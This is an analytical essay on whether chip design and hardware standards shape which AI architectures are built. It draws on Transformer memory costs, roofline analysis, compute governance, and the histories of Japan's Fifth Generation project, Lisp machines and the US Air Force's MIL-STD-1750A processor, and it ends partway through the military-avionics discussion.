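# Whether Hardware Standards Can Shape Which AI Architectures Get Built

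## How chips favour some AI architectures, and who controls their production

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from the American company NVIDIA. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend processors are also accelerators. An AI architecture specifies which operations a model performs, in what order, and on what stored data. Every accelerator runs some operations faster than others, so the choice of chip affects which architectures are cheap to train and use.

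A small number of companies and countries control the design, manufacture and sale of these chips. In principle, they could use a hardware standard to influence which AI architectures get built. A hardware standard is a specification that chips from one or more makers meet, whether a law, a buyer, a consortium or a dominant firm sets it. Whether this works depends on how much costs differ between architectures, who can change those differences, and whether developers respond by redesigning their models or only by rewriting code.

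### The Transformer and its memory

Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of near-identical layers. Each layer begins with attention, in which the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens, and mixes those tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. A feed-forward network then multiplies the numbers representing each token by large matrices of weights, which the model learns in training. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a text together, whereas older recurrent networks had to work through a text one step at a time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, credit this difference with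 making training possible at a far larger scale.

Writing is slower than reading, because the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and starts again. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of every earlier token, the software keeps them in memory and rereads them at each step. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes at 16-bit precision is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

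where the heads are copies of the attention step that run side by side. For Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. At 131,072 tokens, which is more text than that model accepts, the cache would fill 17.2 gigabytes (GB), slightly more than the 16 GB of weights.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic. All the weights, which occupy 93.4 GB, must still be kept in memory because the next token may use any of the experts.

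### What makes a computation cheap or dear

Most of an accelerator's speed comes from its matrix units, circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA's (2022) preliminary figures for its H100 data-centre GPU were 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations per second for the matrix units and 120 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. An architecture whose main operations do not reduce to matrix multiplication is therefore limited to about an eighth as many calculations per second on the same chip. The gap is wider on Google's TPU v5p, where Patel and Singh put the matrix units at 459 trillion calculations per second and JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide to programming these chips, puts the separate vector unit at roughly 7 trillion.

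A chip's memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. An H100 holds 80 GB, too little for Mixtral at 16-bit precision. Memory bandwidth determines how fast the weights reach the circuits. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100's HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation inside it.

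A model too large for one accelerator depends on the interconnect, the links between chips. NVIDIA rates the H100's links to other GPUs at 900 GB per second, compared with 128 GB per second for the standard PCIe connection to the rest of the server. Each exchange also takes a minimum amount of time, however little data is sent. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combining results across the GPUs of an H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds under one common method, even for a single byte. One H100 could perform about 30 billion calculations in that time. Architectures that exchange data often, as MoE models do when their experts sit on different chips, face such delays repeatedly.

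A chip's number format, or the way it encodes numbers in bits, affects how much storage a model needs and how fast it runs. On the H100, moving from the 16-bit BF16 format to the 8-bit FP8 format halves storage and doubles arithmetic speed, but only models that tolerate less precise numbers can benefit.

Finally, a chip's usefulness depends on its software libraries. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1,307 trillion BF16 calculations per second, faster than NVIDIA's H100, but Patel and Singh report an independent test in which it reached only about 620 trillion and ran slower than the H100. They blame AMD's libraries, which are less mature than CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. A hardware standard that covered only the chips would miss much of what ties developers to one supplier.

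### The roofline model and the H100

How these parts combine is easiest to see through a rule that Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed as a visual aid for programmers:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. At low intensity, memory limits the program's speed. Speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, where arithmetic becomes the limit.

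NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion BF16 calculations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up matrices in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, the rate for ordinary matrices is half that, or 989.5 trillion. The chip's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program has to perform about 295 calculations on every byte it fetches to keep the chip fully busy.

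When a model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip fetches each two-byte weight once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition with that weight. Ignoring the smaller traffic of intermediate results, the chip does 2,000 calculations for two bytes fetched, or 1,000 per byte, which is well above the threshold.

When generating a token for a single user, the chip performs only two calculations for each two-byte weight it fetches. Memory bandwidth therefore limits it to 3.35 trillion calculations per second, about 0.3 per cent of its peak. For Llama 3 8B, fetching the 16 GB of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds, so faster matrix units would hardly help. FP8 would speed up generation by halving the bytes fetched, but it also doubles the arithmetic peak, so the chip would still reach only about 0.3 per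 cent of it.

The usual remedy is to serve many users in one batch, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that users share the weights, but each needs a separate KV cache. Reaching the threshold takes about 295 users. For Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 tokens of context per user, their caches would need about 158 GB, but an H100 has room for at most about 119 such users after loading the weights. Services that promise quick replies use even smaller batches. NVIDIA accordingly describes this kind of generation as memory-bound.

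Architecture choices can shrink the cache. In Llama 3 8B, groups of attention heads share their keys and values. The older Llama 2 7B, of similar size, gives every head its own, so its cache is four times as large and only about 31 users would fit. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, by contrast, need larger batches. Mixtral sends each token to two of eight experts, so each expert processes on average a quarter of the batch. The batch must therefore be four times as large, about 1,180 tokens, for the experts' weights to be reused as much as a dense model's.

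The threshold is about the same across competing chips. The ratios below are the peak speeds in Patel and Singh's review divided by the memory bandwidths.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Calculations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 5.3 | 247 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
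| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 7.37 | 313 |
| Groq LPU | 188 | 80 (on the chip) | 2.4 |

A developer who moves from NVIDIA to AMD or Google chips has to rewrite code but still wants large matrix multiplications in large batches. In that sense the industry has a de facto standard. Groq, an American start-up, has made a different trade-off. Its chip keeps all data in fast memory on the processor itself, which suits token-by-token generation, but each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so serving a model of 70 billion weights takes around 576 chips.

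The roofline gives only an upper limit on performance. Patel and Singh report that FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for computing attention, reached about 35 per cent of the H100's peak, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for a well-tuned matrix multiplication. Part of the apparent hardware penalty is due to software that has not yet been fully optimised.

### The hardware lottery

Cost differences of this size affect which research ideas survive. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers try many ideas on the machines they have, and the ideas that run well produce results and attract funding and followers. An idea that wins this way may still be the best one, but its success is only weak evidence of that.

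Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the day handled large matrix multiplications badly, and deep networks won wide acceptance only after researchers repurposed graphics chips in the 2000s. She notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, while a paper from the following year reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

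Hooker's example of a design that may have lost out is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. She cites 2019 work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on why it is hard to train. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. This is good evidence that the hardware puts capsule networks at a disadvantage, but it does not establish that the world lost a better image classifier. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

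The main objection is that good ideas lead to hardware that suits them. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) accept that GPUs tipped machine translation towards neural networks. They add that researchers also direct hardware design, because writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available helps create a market for those chips. Chipmakers do respond to demand. For the H200, NVIDIA kept the arithmetic speed of the H100 but raised the memory to 141 GB and its bandwidth to 4.8 TB per second, which mainly helps Transformers generate text. Hooker herself expected new chips to accommodate several methods of compressing neural networks that older chips ran badly.

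Hooker estimates, using 2019 figures, that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore back models that already have customers. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) observes that algorithms change within weeks or months, and fears that chips optimised for Transformers could marginalise alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time.

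A new idea therefore has to work well on chips suited to other architectures before anyone will build chips for it. Variations on a successful architecture can do this, so the objection is strong for them but much weaker for a real departure. The Transformer did not face this obstacle. It ran well on the chips of its day, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that its inventors needed about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers had.

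### From chip design to data centre

No one deliberately chooses which AI architectures the hardware lottery favours. Anyone who wanted to influence this would have to act at some step in the production of accelerators.

Production begins with a design firm. GPUs bring in roughly 80 per cent of accelerator revenue, and Patel and Singh cite a projection that NVIDIA will hold 70 to 75 per cent of the market through the decade. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Engineers lay out the circuits with design software, most of it from three suppliers: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, then makes the processor. TSMC of Taiwan, which produces NVIDIA's H100, held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below in 2020, and Samsung held the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues.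 TSMC relies on lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them.

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is produced separately from the processor. The International Energy Agency, whose analysis Patel and Singh cite, says a shortage of HBM began in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Packaging plants mount the memory stacks and the processor on a shared base, because only short, dense wiring can carry several terabytes per second. TSMC also does much of this packaging. The main buyers are cloud companies. By the agency's count, the five largest technology firms together invested more than $400 billion in data centres in 2025.

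| Step | Lever | Effect on architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Design firm | Chooses matrix units, number formats, memory, links and libraries | Direct: sets the relative cost of operations |
| Design software | Grants or refuses licences | Limits who can offer an alternative chip |
| Foundry | Accepts or refuses a design | Can exclude a type of chip, if someone sets the rule |
| Lithography | Sells or withholds machines | None directly: limits the number and quality of chips |
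| HBM | Allocates scarce memory | Raises the cost of large KV caches and MoE models |
| Packaging | Allocates capacity | Limits how many chips can have HBM |
| Cloud buyer | Writes purchase specifications, orders its own chips | Direct, if the orders are large enough |

The most tightly controlled steps in chip production have little to do with AI architecture. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but they can print chips for any architecture. Withholding them reduces how many advanced chips a country can make. This favours some kinds of model only indirectly, by giving developers with too few chips or slow links between them a reason to design models that need less computation or data transfer, as DeepSeek did under US export limits.

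Chip designers and large buyers do influence how efficiently chips run some operations relative to others, and control is looser at this level. Amazon has built a cluster of roughly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028 from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Customers of that size can pay for hardware that favours different operations. NVIDIA, the dominant firm, can also buy access to a rival approach. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its founder and core engineers.

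### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues make a general case for governing AI through compute, or computing power, based on four properties. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of data or code can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links, and US export rules use such measurements to set thresholds. Its supply is also concentrated, and newcomers cannot add to it quickly. Extreme ultraviolet lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

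Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities for a regulator from these properties. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Enforcement means stopping rule violations, for example by physically limiting the links between chips. Allocation means influencing which AI systems are built, when, and by whom. Of the three, allocation comes closest to steering architectures.

However, Sastry and colleagues' argument mostly concerns how much computing power an actor has. An architecture is an algorithm, and they rate algorithms low on detectability and only medium on excludability. A regulator could know how many H100s are in a building and still not know whether they are running a Transformer. To steer architectures through hardware, a regulator would need chips that favour the right computations or report what they run.

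The paper also acknowledges weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, some dangerous models need little of it, and controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and control over compute can concentrate power. Several of the mechanisms the paper describes still needed basic research when it was published, and its many authors disagree about which would be desirable.

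### Three levels of change

Hardware can affect AI at different levels. It may affect only the implementation, meaning the code that carries out a computation and the way it divides the work among chips. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in small tiles and avoids writing the full table of token comparisons to HBM, which makes the Transformer faster without changing its structure. Hardware may also lead developers to change the architecture itself, such as its layers, its form of attention or its use of experts. The sharing of keys and values in Llama 3 is a change of this kind because it alters what the model stores. It shrinks the cache but slightly reduces quality. At the broadest level, hardware may favour a whole approach to AI, such as logic programming, in which a program reasons from explicit rules, or neural networks, which learn from data.

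Developers have good reason to try shallow changes, such as new code, first, because these can spare them the expense of retraining a model and the risk of making it worse. Evidence that engineers worked hard to fit a model to a chip therefore does not by itself show that the chip shaped the model's architecture, let alone the approach behind it.

Five questions help to tell real steering from coincidence:

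1. Who set the hardware?
2. By what lever: money, law, purchasing, market dominance, or control of supply?
3. What changed in the models, and at which of the three levels?
4. Would it have changed anyway?
5. What did it cost, and who paid?

The fourth is the hardest because a smaller KV cache saves money on every accelerator in wide use, so developers may have adopted it even without the new chip or rule that came before it. The best evidence comes from comparing developers who had different hardware at the same time, or from a design choice that makes sense only under one particular restriction. Cost matters because a government can attract users to almost any standard by subsidising it heavily enough, and a standard that developers follow only while the subsidy lasts has not changed the field much.

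## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American Lisp machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began building computers for a single approach to AI, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. MITI's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project lasted eleven years and covered everything from processors to applications. The motives were partly commercial. A programme that MITI coordinated had recently helped Japanese firms dominate the memory chip market. Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist and critic of the project, wrote in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that the ministry hoped to repeat this success in computers and to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology.

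### Logic programming and its unit of speed

The best-known logic language is Prolog, which came out of European research in the 1970s. A Prolog program can be as short as three lines:

    parent(hana, ken).
    parent(ken, yui).
    grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

The first two lines state that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui. The third is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Hana's grandchildren, the system matches the question to the rule, which leaves two smaller questions. It finds that Hana is a parent of Ken, puts Ken in place of Y, and finds that Ken is a parent of Yui. If Hana had a second child, the system could go back and try that child too. Because of this backtracking, the programmer does not have to specify how to search for an answer.

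The example takes three successful matches, and each counts as one logical inference. The planners set their targets in logical inferences per second (LIPS) because, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, they expected inference from a store of knowledge to be the central operation of future computing. The usual measures, such as arithmetic operations per second, were poor indicators of how fast a machine could draw inferences.

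### The project and its machines

Planning took three years, from 1979 to 1981, and involved well over a hundred committee meetings by the count of Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, whose account Kahaner (1993) relays in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The committee proposed a logic programming language as the interface between hardware and software. This was in effect a hardware standard, since every machine would have to run the language efficiently. The final prototype was to have about 1,000 processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS).

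MITI and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to do the work, and the companies supplied many of its engineers. Michard (1992) reports that ICOT started with about 40 researchers and grew to about 200, including foreign visitors. MITI paid the whole research budget of about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by the conversion in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Furukawa breaks the budget down as follows, in rounded figures.

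| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget (billion yen) | Main machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8 | PSI, a workstation with one processor |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 22 | Multi-PSI, a parallel prototype made from PSI processors |
| Final | 1989–92 | 24.6 | PIM, a parallel machine in five models |

The PSI workstations ran an extended form of Prolog, and ICOT wrote even their operating system in it. But Prolog suited the parallel machines poorly because it could not describe activities that run side by side. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, to solve this problem. A program in this language checks the conditions of several rules, commits to one whose conditions hold, and discards the others. It never backtracks, so its parts can run on different processors and wait for each other's results only when they need them. ICOT based its main language,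 KL1, on this design.

KL1 lacked Prolog's automatic search, which had been much of Prolog's appeal. Chikayama (1994) acknowledges in *Parallel Basic Software* that this made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog, and that ICOT developed a theorem prover, MGTP, partly to fill the gap. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) notes that the word "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, reflected a hope of recovering Prolog's search abilities later, but the language did not fundamentally change before the project ended. The demand for parallel hardware had therefore changed the style of programming the hardware was meant to support.

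The largest parallel machine, PIM/p, had 512 processors in groups of eight that shared memory. They had special instructions for KL1 and marked each item of data with its type. ICOT's demonstration guide, *Parallel Inference System*, gives 300,000 to 600,000 KL1 steps per second for one processor and about 250 million for the full machine. A KL1 step roughly equals one logical inference or, by the guide's conversion, about 14 ordinary machine instructions. These speeds come from a very small program that joins two lists, so they give little idea of how fast useful software would run. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, credits the institute with reaching 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). Both figures meet the lower end of the target, with about half the planned number of processors.

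The theorem prover, MGTP, is better evidence that the machines worked. ICOT reported that it ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. Stickel, a theorem-proving researcher who spent nine months at ICOT, writes that a 256-processor PIM took three hours to solve an open mathematical problem that would have taken a single processor a month.

### The Lisp machines

In the United States, AI researchers mostly programmed in Lisp, an older language that represents knowledge as lists of symbols. Some of them built their own computers, and by 1979 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had made more than 30 Lisp machines. Two companies grew out of this work, Lisp Machines Inc. in 1979 and Symbolics in 1980, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. Unlike ICOT, these companies depended on sales, and their customers were people who already wrote Lisp.

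One purpose of the special hardware was to speed up Lisp's type checks. A Lisp variable may hold a whole number at one moment and a list at the next, so an ordinary processor has to run extra instructions to check the types of two values before adding them. Lisp machines stored a few extra bits, called a tag, with each word of memory to record its type. The hardware could check the tags while it did the addition, and it interrupted the program only if the types were unsuitable.

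The second source of overhead was garbage collection, which reclaims memory that a program no longer uses. The system has to follow every reference from one piece of data to another to find that memory. The tags distinguished references from plain numbers, and the hardware in some machines also tracked references to recently created data, which is the most likely to become garbage soon. The system could then clean up small areas of memory frequently instead of stopping for a long sweep.

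By 1988 manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines, and Lisp Machines Inc. had gone bankrupt. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems, with mass-produced microprocessors and better Lisp compilers, were by then fast enough for most Lisp users and much cheaper. They also ran the other software their owners needed. Symbolics survived into the 1990s, but few customers still wanted Lisp hardware.

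### Why general-purpose chips caught up

Stickel gives an economic explanation for the decline of both kinds of machine. A processor designed for one language can outperform a general-purpose one from the same period, but its maker has to recover the development costs from far fewer customers. The maker of a mass-market chip earns enough to keep improving it, and eventually it becomes competitive even at work it is poorly suited to.

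Furukawa reported that the speed of a single ICOT inference processor had quadrupled every three years. If general-purpose chips improved at the same rate, a specialized processor would lose a fourfold lead in three years unless someone paid for a new design. MITI paid for new designs in Japan as long as the project lasted, but the Lisp companies had to fund theirs from a few thousand sales.

In a two-year follow-on project that began in 1993, ICOT tested the value of its special hardware by writing KLIC, which translates KL1 into C, a language that almost any computer can run. Ordinary processors have no hardware for type tags, so KLIC stores the tags in unused bits of memory addresses. If every data item starts at an address divisible by four, the last two bits of the address are always zero and can record the item's type. C compilers can allow for these bits in the instruction that fetches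 the data, so the tags add almost no work.

Chikayama's team then ran the single-processor part of KLIC on PIM/p. KLIC did not use the machine's special features, yet on average it was about as fast as the original KL1 system, which did. The engineers had not expected this. The comparison slightly favours KLIC, because it stored references in 32 bits instead of 64 and did not support sharing memory between processors. KLIC was much slower when one part of a program had to wait for another, although few programs did this often. Even so, the result casts doubt on Stickel's judgement two years earlier that the special processors gave KL1 a real gain in speed.

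The links between processors were harder to replace. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that KLIC's performance across several workstations depended entirely on the general-purpose software that passed messages between them, whereas the PIMs had a dedicated network. Chikayama's team had to redesign some programs to reduce communication. Special hardware was probably more useful for connecting the processors than for the processors themselves.

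Logic programmers had a way to avoid depending on one kind of machine. In 1983, a year after ICOT opened, David Warren described an abstract machine, a set of simple instructions that existed only on paper. A Prolog compiler could produce these instructions, and a small program could then translate them for any available computer. *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* calls this design the standard basis for implementing Prolog. ICOT used a similar intermediate language to run KL1 on its five different PIM models. Such a software standard makes it easy to move programs to a faster chip, which weakens the case for buying a specialized one.

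### Whether logic was the wrong choice

The speed of ordinary chips explains why the special machines lost, but not why logic programming failed to become the main approach to AI, since it could run on ordinary chips too. KLIC, which ran on them, was free and about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, a widely used system, on a set of standard test programs. Chikayama reports that many researchers outside the project adopted ICOT's software, but logic programming remained a specialist field. If a lack of fast machines had been the main obstacle, KLIC should have made more difference.

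MITI's inference machines had no special circuits for matrix multiplication, which the neural networks that now dominate AI depend on. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that it is unfair to say the planners backed the wrong kind of AI, because neural networks were "a good seven years away" when they made their decision. This fits the history of the hardware lottery, in which most of the necessary algorithms existed only by the end of the 1980s. But American laboratories were using Lisp, so Treleaven goes too far when he says that the planners had no alternative to logic. Choosing Lisp would probably not have saved the hardware, given what happened to the companies that chose it.

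In his *Report*, Shapiro (1992) accepts that the project's applications proved logic programming practical but says they did not show that it was superior to other methods. His own work on parallel logic languages had influenced KL1, so he had no obvious reason to play down the project's success. Hassan Aït-Kaci, another logic programmer, quoted in Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), blamed the later lack of interest in the field partly on colleagues who treated Prolog's method as the only way to program in logic.

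### Too few programmers

Most programmers could not reuse their existing programs on a PIM because KL1 was its only high-level language. They also had to learn an unfamiliar operating system, PIMOS. Chikayama lists both as obstacles to wider use, along with the hardware, which ICOT had designed as an experiment without much attention to cost. Large KL1 programs were also difficult to move to ordinary computers because they relied so heavily on PIMOS, according to ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC*.

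ICOT tried to show what the machines could do by writing applications itself, in fields such as chip design, genetics and legal reasoning. Shapiro argued that people who needed such programs should have written them, rather than developers working in what he called an "artificial setup". Industry was a difficult market for any new language. Stickel, who had long experience with Lisp and Prolog, complained that companies ignored the languages' merits and that success often depended on other things, as it did for MS-DOS and C.

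The lack of users also made the economic problem worse, because there were no sales to pay for the next generation of chips. But having some users was not enough, since Lisp machines had paying customers and experienced programmers and were still displaced by cheaper general-purpose workstations. A specialized chip needs enough buyers to keep up with the investment in ordinary chips, and neither MITI nor the Lisp companies came close to attracting that many.

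### What the money achieved

The project's defenders emphasise what it did for engineers and researchers more than the machines it built. Tick, who worked at the institute in the late 1980s, writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that it brought together engineers from competing companies, put them in contact with universities and foreign researchers, and gave them electronic mail, which was still unusual in Japanese firms. It also produced an unusually large number of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its researchers became professors. Tick admits that he has not substantiated his view of these benefits, and he asks whether creating such networks requires a national project of this size. The companies also gained some experience in designing processors, though he thinks they could have gained it from a more conventional design.

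The project also produced technical gains. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with advances in parallel machines, scheduling, databases and theorem proving. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praises the speed the project gained from parallelism and its use of logic to design hardware and software together. Many of these results did not depend on the special processors, and engineers could apply them elsewhere.

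Most of this praise comes from people with an interest in the project. Uchida and Fuchi's *Preface* to the 1992 evaluations explains that ICOT had asked its overseas research collaborators to present their opinions. Shapiro, one of those collaborators, describes the workshop as "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted MITI to keep ICOT open. The criticisms in these reports therefore deserve more weight than the compliments. Even friendly evaluators agreed that the hardware had no commercial appeal.

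MITI's money and coordination were enough to produce working machines that met the minimum speed target within roughly the ten years planned. The project used its extra year to evaluate and improve them. But MITI's support did not create demand for the machines. The budget went into development, whereas China's present programme also steers purchases. Japan's computer manufacturers part-owned ICOT, lent it their engineers and knew its machines better than anyone, but according to Hewitt they refused to turn them into products.

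The project might have had more influence with a smaller hardware goal. Haridi and Sundström argue in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that ICOT should have responded to the shift towards general-purpose hardware, which they date from 1985. It could have set a standard for how the new mass-market processors should support symbolic languages, perhaps only with tags and features that helped several processors work together. Japanese manufacturers could then have added these features to chips that customers would buy anyway. Such a standard would not have made logic programming popular, and the KLIC results suggest that the gain in speed might have been small. But it would have cost far less than a separate line of computers, and nobody would have had to give up existing software to use it.

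## Standards set by a government buyer: the US Air Force processor and the Clipper chip

Japan's ministry paid engineers to develop computers that hardly anyone bought. A government can instead publish a specification, commit to buying products that meet it, and leave companies to design them. The United States did this with a processor for military aircraft in 1980 and an encryption chip for telephones in 1993. More than a dozen organisations built computers to the Air Force's specification, but almost no one outside the government bought the encryption chip.

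### One instruction set for military aircraft

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out and the bit pattern that represents each one. To add two numbers, a program might load the first from memory into a register (a small store inside the processor), add the second to it, and write the result back to memory. Processors with different instruction sets use different bit patterns for these steps, so a program translated for one will not run on another. To avoid writing these instructions by hand, programmers need a compiler, which translates a more readable language into the instructions of a particular processor.

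By the late 1970s the American armed services owned computers with many different instruction sets and had to maintain compilers, programs and spare parts for all of them. The Defense Science Board's *Embedded Computer Resources (ECR) Acquisition and Management* (1982), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, cites an industry forecast that spending on computers inside weapons and other military systems would rise from $4.1 billion in 1980 to almost $38 billion in 1990. Spare parts alone cost the Navy at least $30 million for each type of computer it used throughout the fleet.

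The U.S. Air Force's *Sixteen-Bit Computer Instruction Set Architecture* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1750A, defined one instruction set for the computers in its aircraft. It fixed everything a programmer could see, such as instructions, registers and number formats. It left out speed, circuits and manufacturing technology, so suppliers could use any processor design that ran the same programs. The Air Force expected to reuse compilers across aircraft and to write software before the hardware was ready.

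The Air Force bought computers separately for each aircraft rather than choosing a single computer or paying for its development, so companies had to compete each time. One of its test facilities certified that their machines followed the standard, and a control board froze the instruction set for at least three years so that companies could recover their costs. *DOD Should Change Its Approach To Reducing Computer Software Proliferation* (GAO, 1983), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, states that nine companies, including IBM and Westinghouse, had built and tested 1750A computers by May 1983. Ten more companies and British research establishments had untested machines or were developing them. The Department of Defense (1984) told Congress that the Air Force required the standard for all 16-bit aircraft electronics, while the Army and Navy only permitted it.

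The standard spread well beyond its first customer. Computers built to it flew in F-16 fighters, Apache Longbow helicopters and Titan IV rockets. Space agencies also adopted it, partly because several firms made processors for it that could withstand radiation. NASA's Cassini probe to Saturn and the European comet probe Rosetta both carried 1750A processors.

### Whether to standardise the hardware or the language

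In the early 1980s the Pentagon considered a wider rule, Instruction 5000.5X, that would have limited all three services to a short list of instruction sets. The Defense Science Board supported it. Its task force argued that fewer types of computer would be easier to repair in wartime, and that the government had to control the instruction sets because a company might change its own for commercial reasons. The task force also argued that a common programming language would not be enough.

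GAO's auditors thought that a common language would be the better standard. Software had become the larger part of a computer's lifetime cost, and the Pentagon already had a new language, Ada, that compilers could translate for many processors. GAO cited predictions that a single language would save $1.5 billion a year. The auditors thought that requiring special military instruction sets would discourage commercial computer makers from bidding and make the government pay for advances that those companies' other customers were already funding. They pointed to firms that had used their own money to make rugged versions of Digital Equipment, Data General and Intel computers. They accepted 1750A as a temporary solution, but feared that the Air Force would keep using it for too long in order to protect programs written in JOVIAL, an older language.

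The savings were forecasts, and GAO was too optimistic about how easily software could move between processors. The Department of Defense warned that large Ada programs were still hard to transfer between instruction sets, but it largely came to agree with GAO about the hardware. The department abandoned Instruction 5000.5X, although the Air Force kept its own 16-bit rule. It also encouraged the use of commercial microprocessors, provided that they could run Ada, survive military conditions and come from more than one supplier. The department noted that high production volumes made the microprocessors' prices "extremely attractive".

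### How commercial processors overtook the standard

A 1750A processor could address 65,536 words of 16 bits each, or 128 kilobytes. An optional extension raised this to about 2 megabytes. Intel's 80386, a 32-bit commercial processor from 1985, could address 4 gigabytes, about 2,000 times as much as the extended 1750A. Engineers drafted a successor, 1750B, but the government never issued a final version because attention had moved to 32-bit chips. John Rhea, a defence journalist, wrote in the late 1990s that 1750A had remained virtually unchanged through successive generations of microprocessors.

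Freezing the standard made it worth building to, but also limited how much the processors could improve. Manufacturers could use better circuits to run the same instructions faster, but they could not add much memory or a new kind of operation without departing from the standard. They also had far fewer customers than Intel to pay for improvements, the same disadvantage that had driven Lisp machines off the market.

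The services then tried standardising on a commercial chip. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Microprocessors*, a joint working group got the designers of the F-22 fighter and the Comanche helicopter to agree on Intel's 80960 as the central processor. This gave them a modern design, but commercial products do not stay on sale for the decades that an aircraft serves. The National Academies' *Aging Avionics in Military Aircraft* (2001) put the usual replacement cycle for commercial electronics at 18 months or less.

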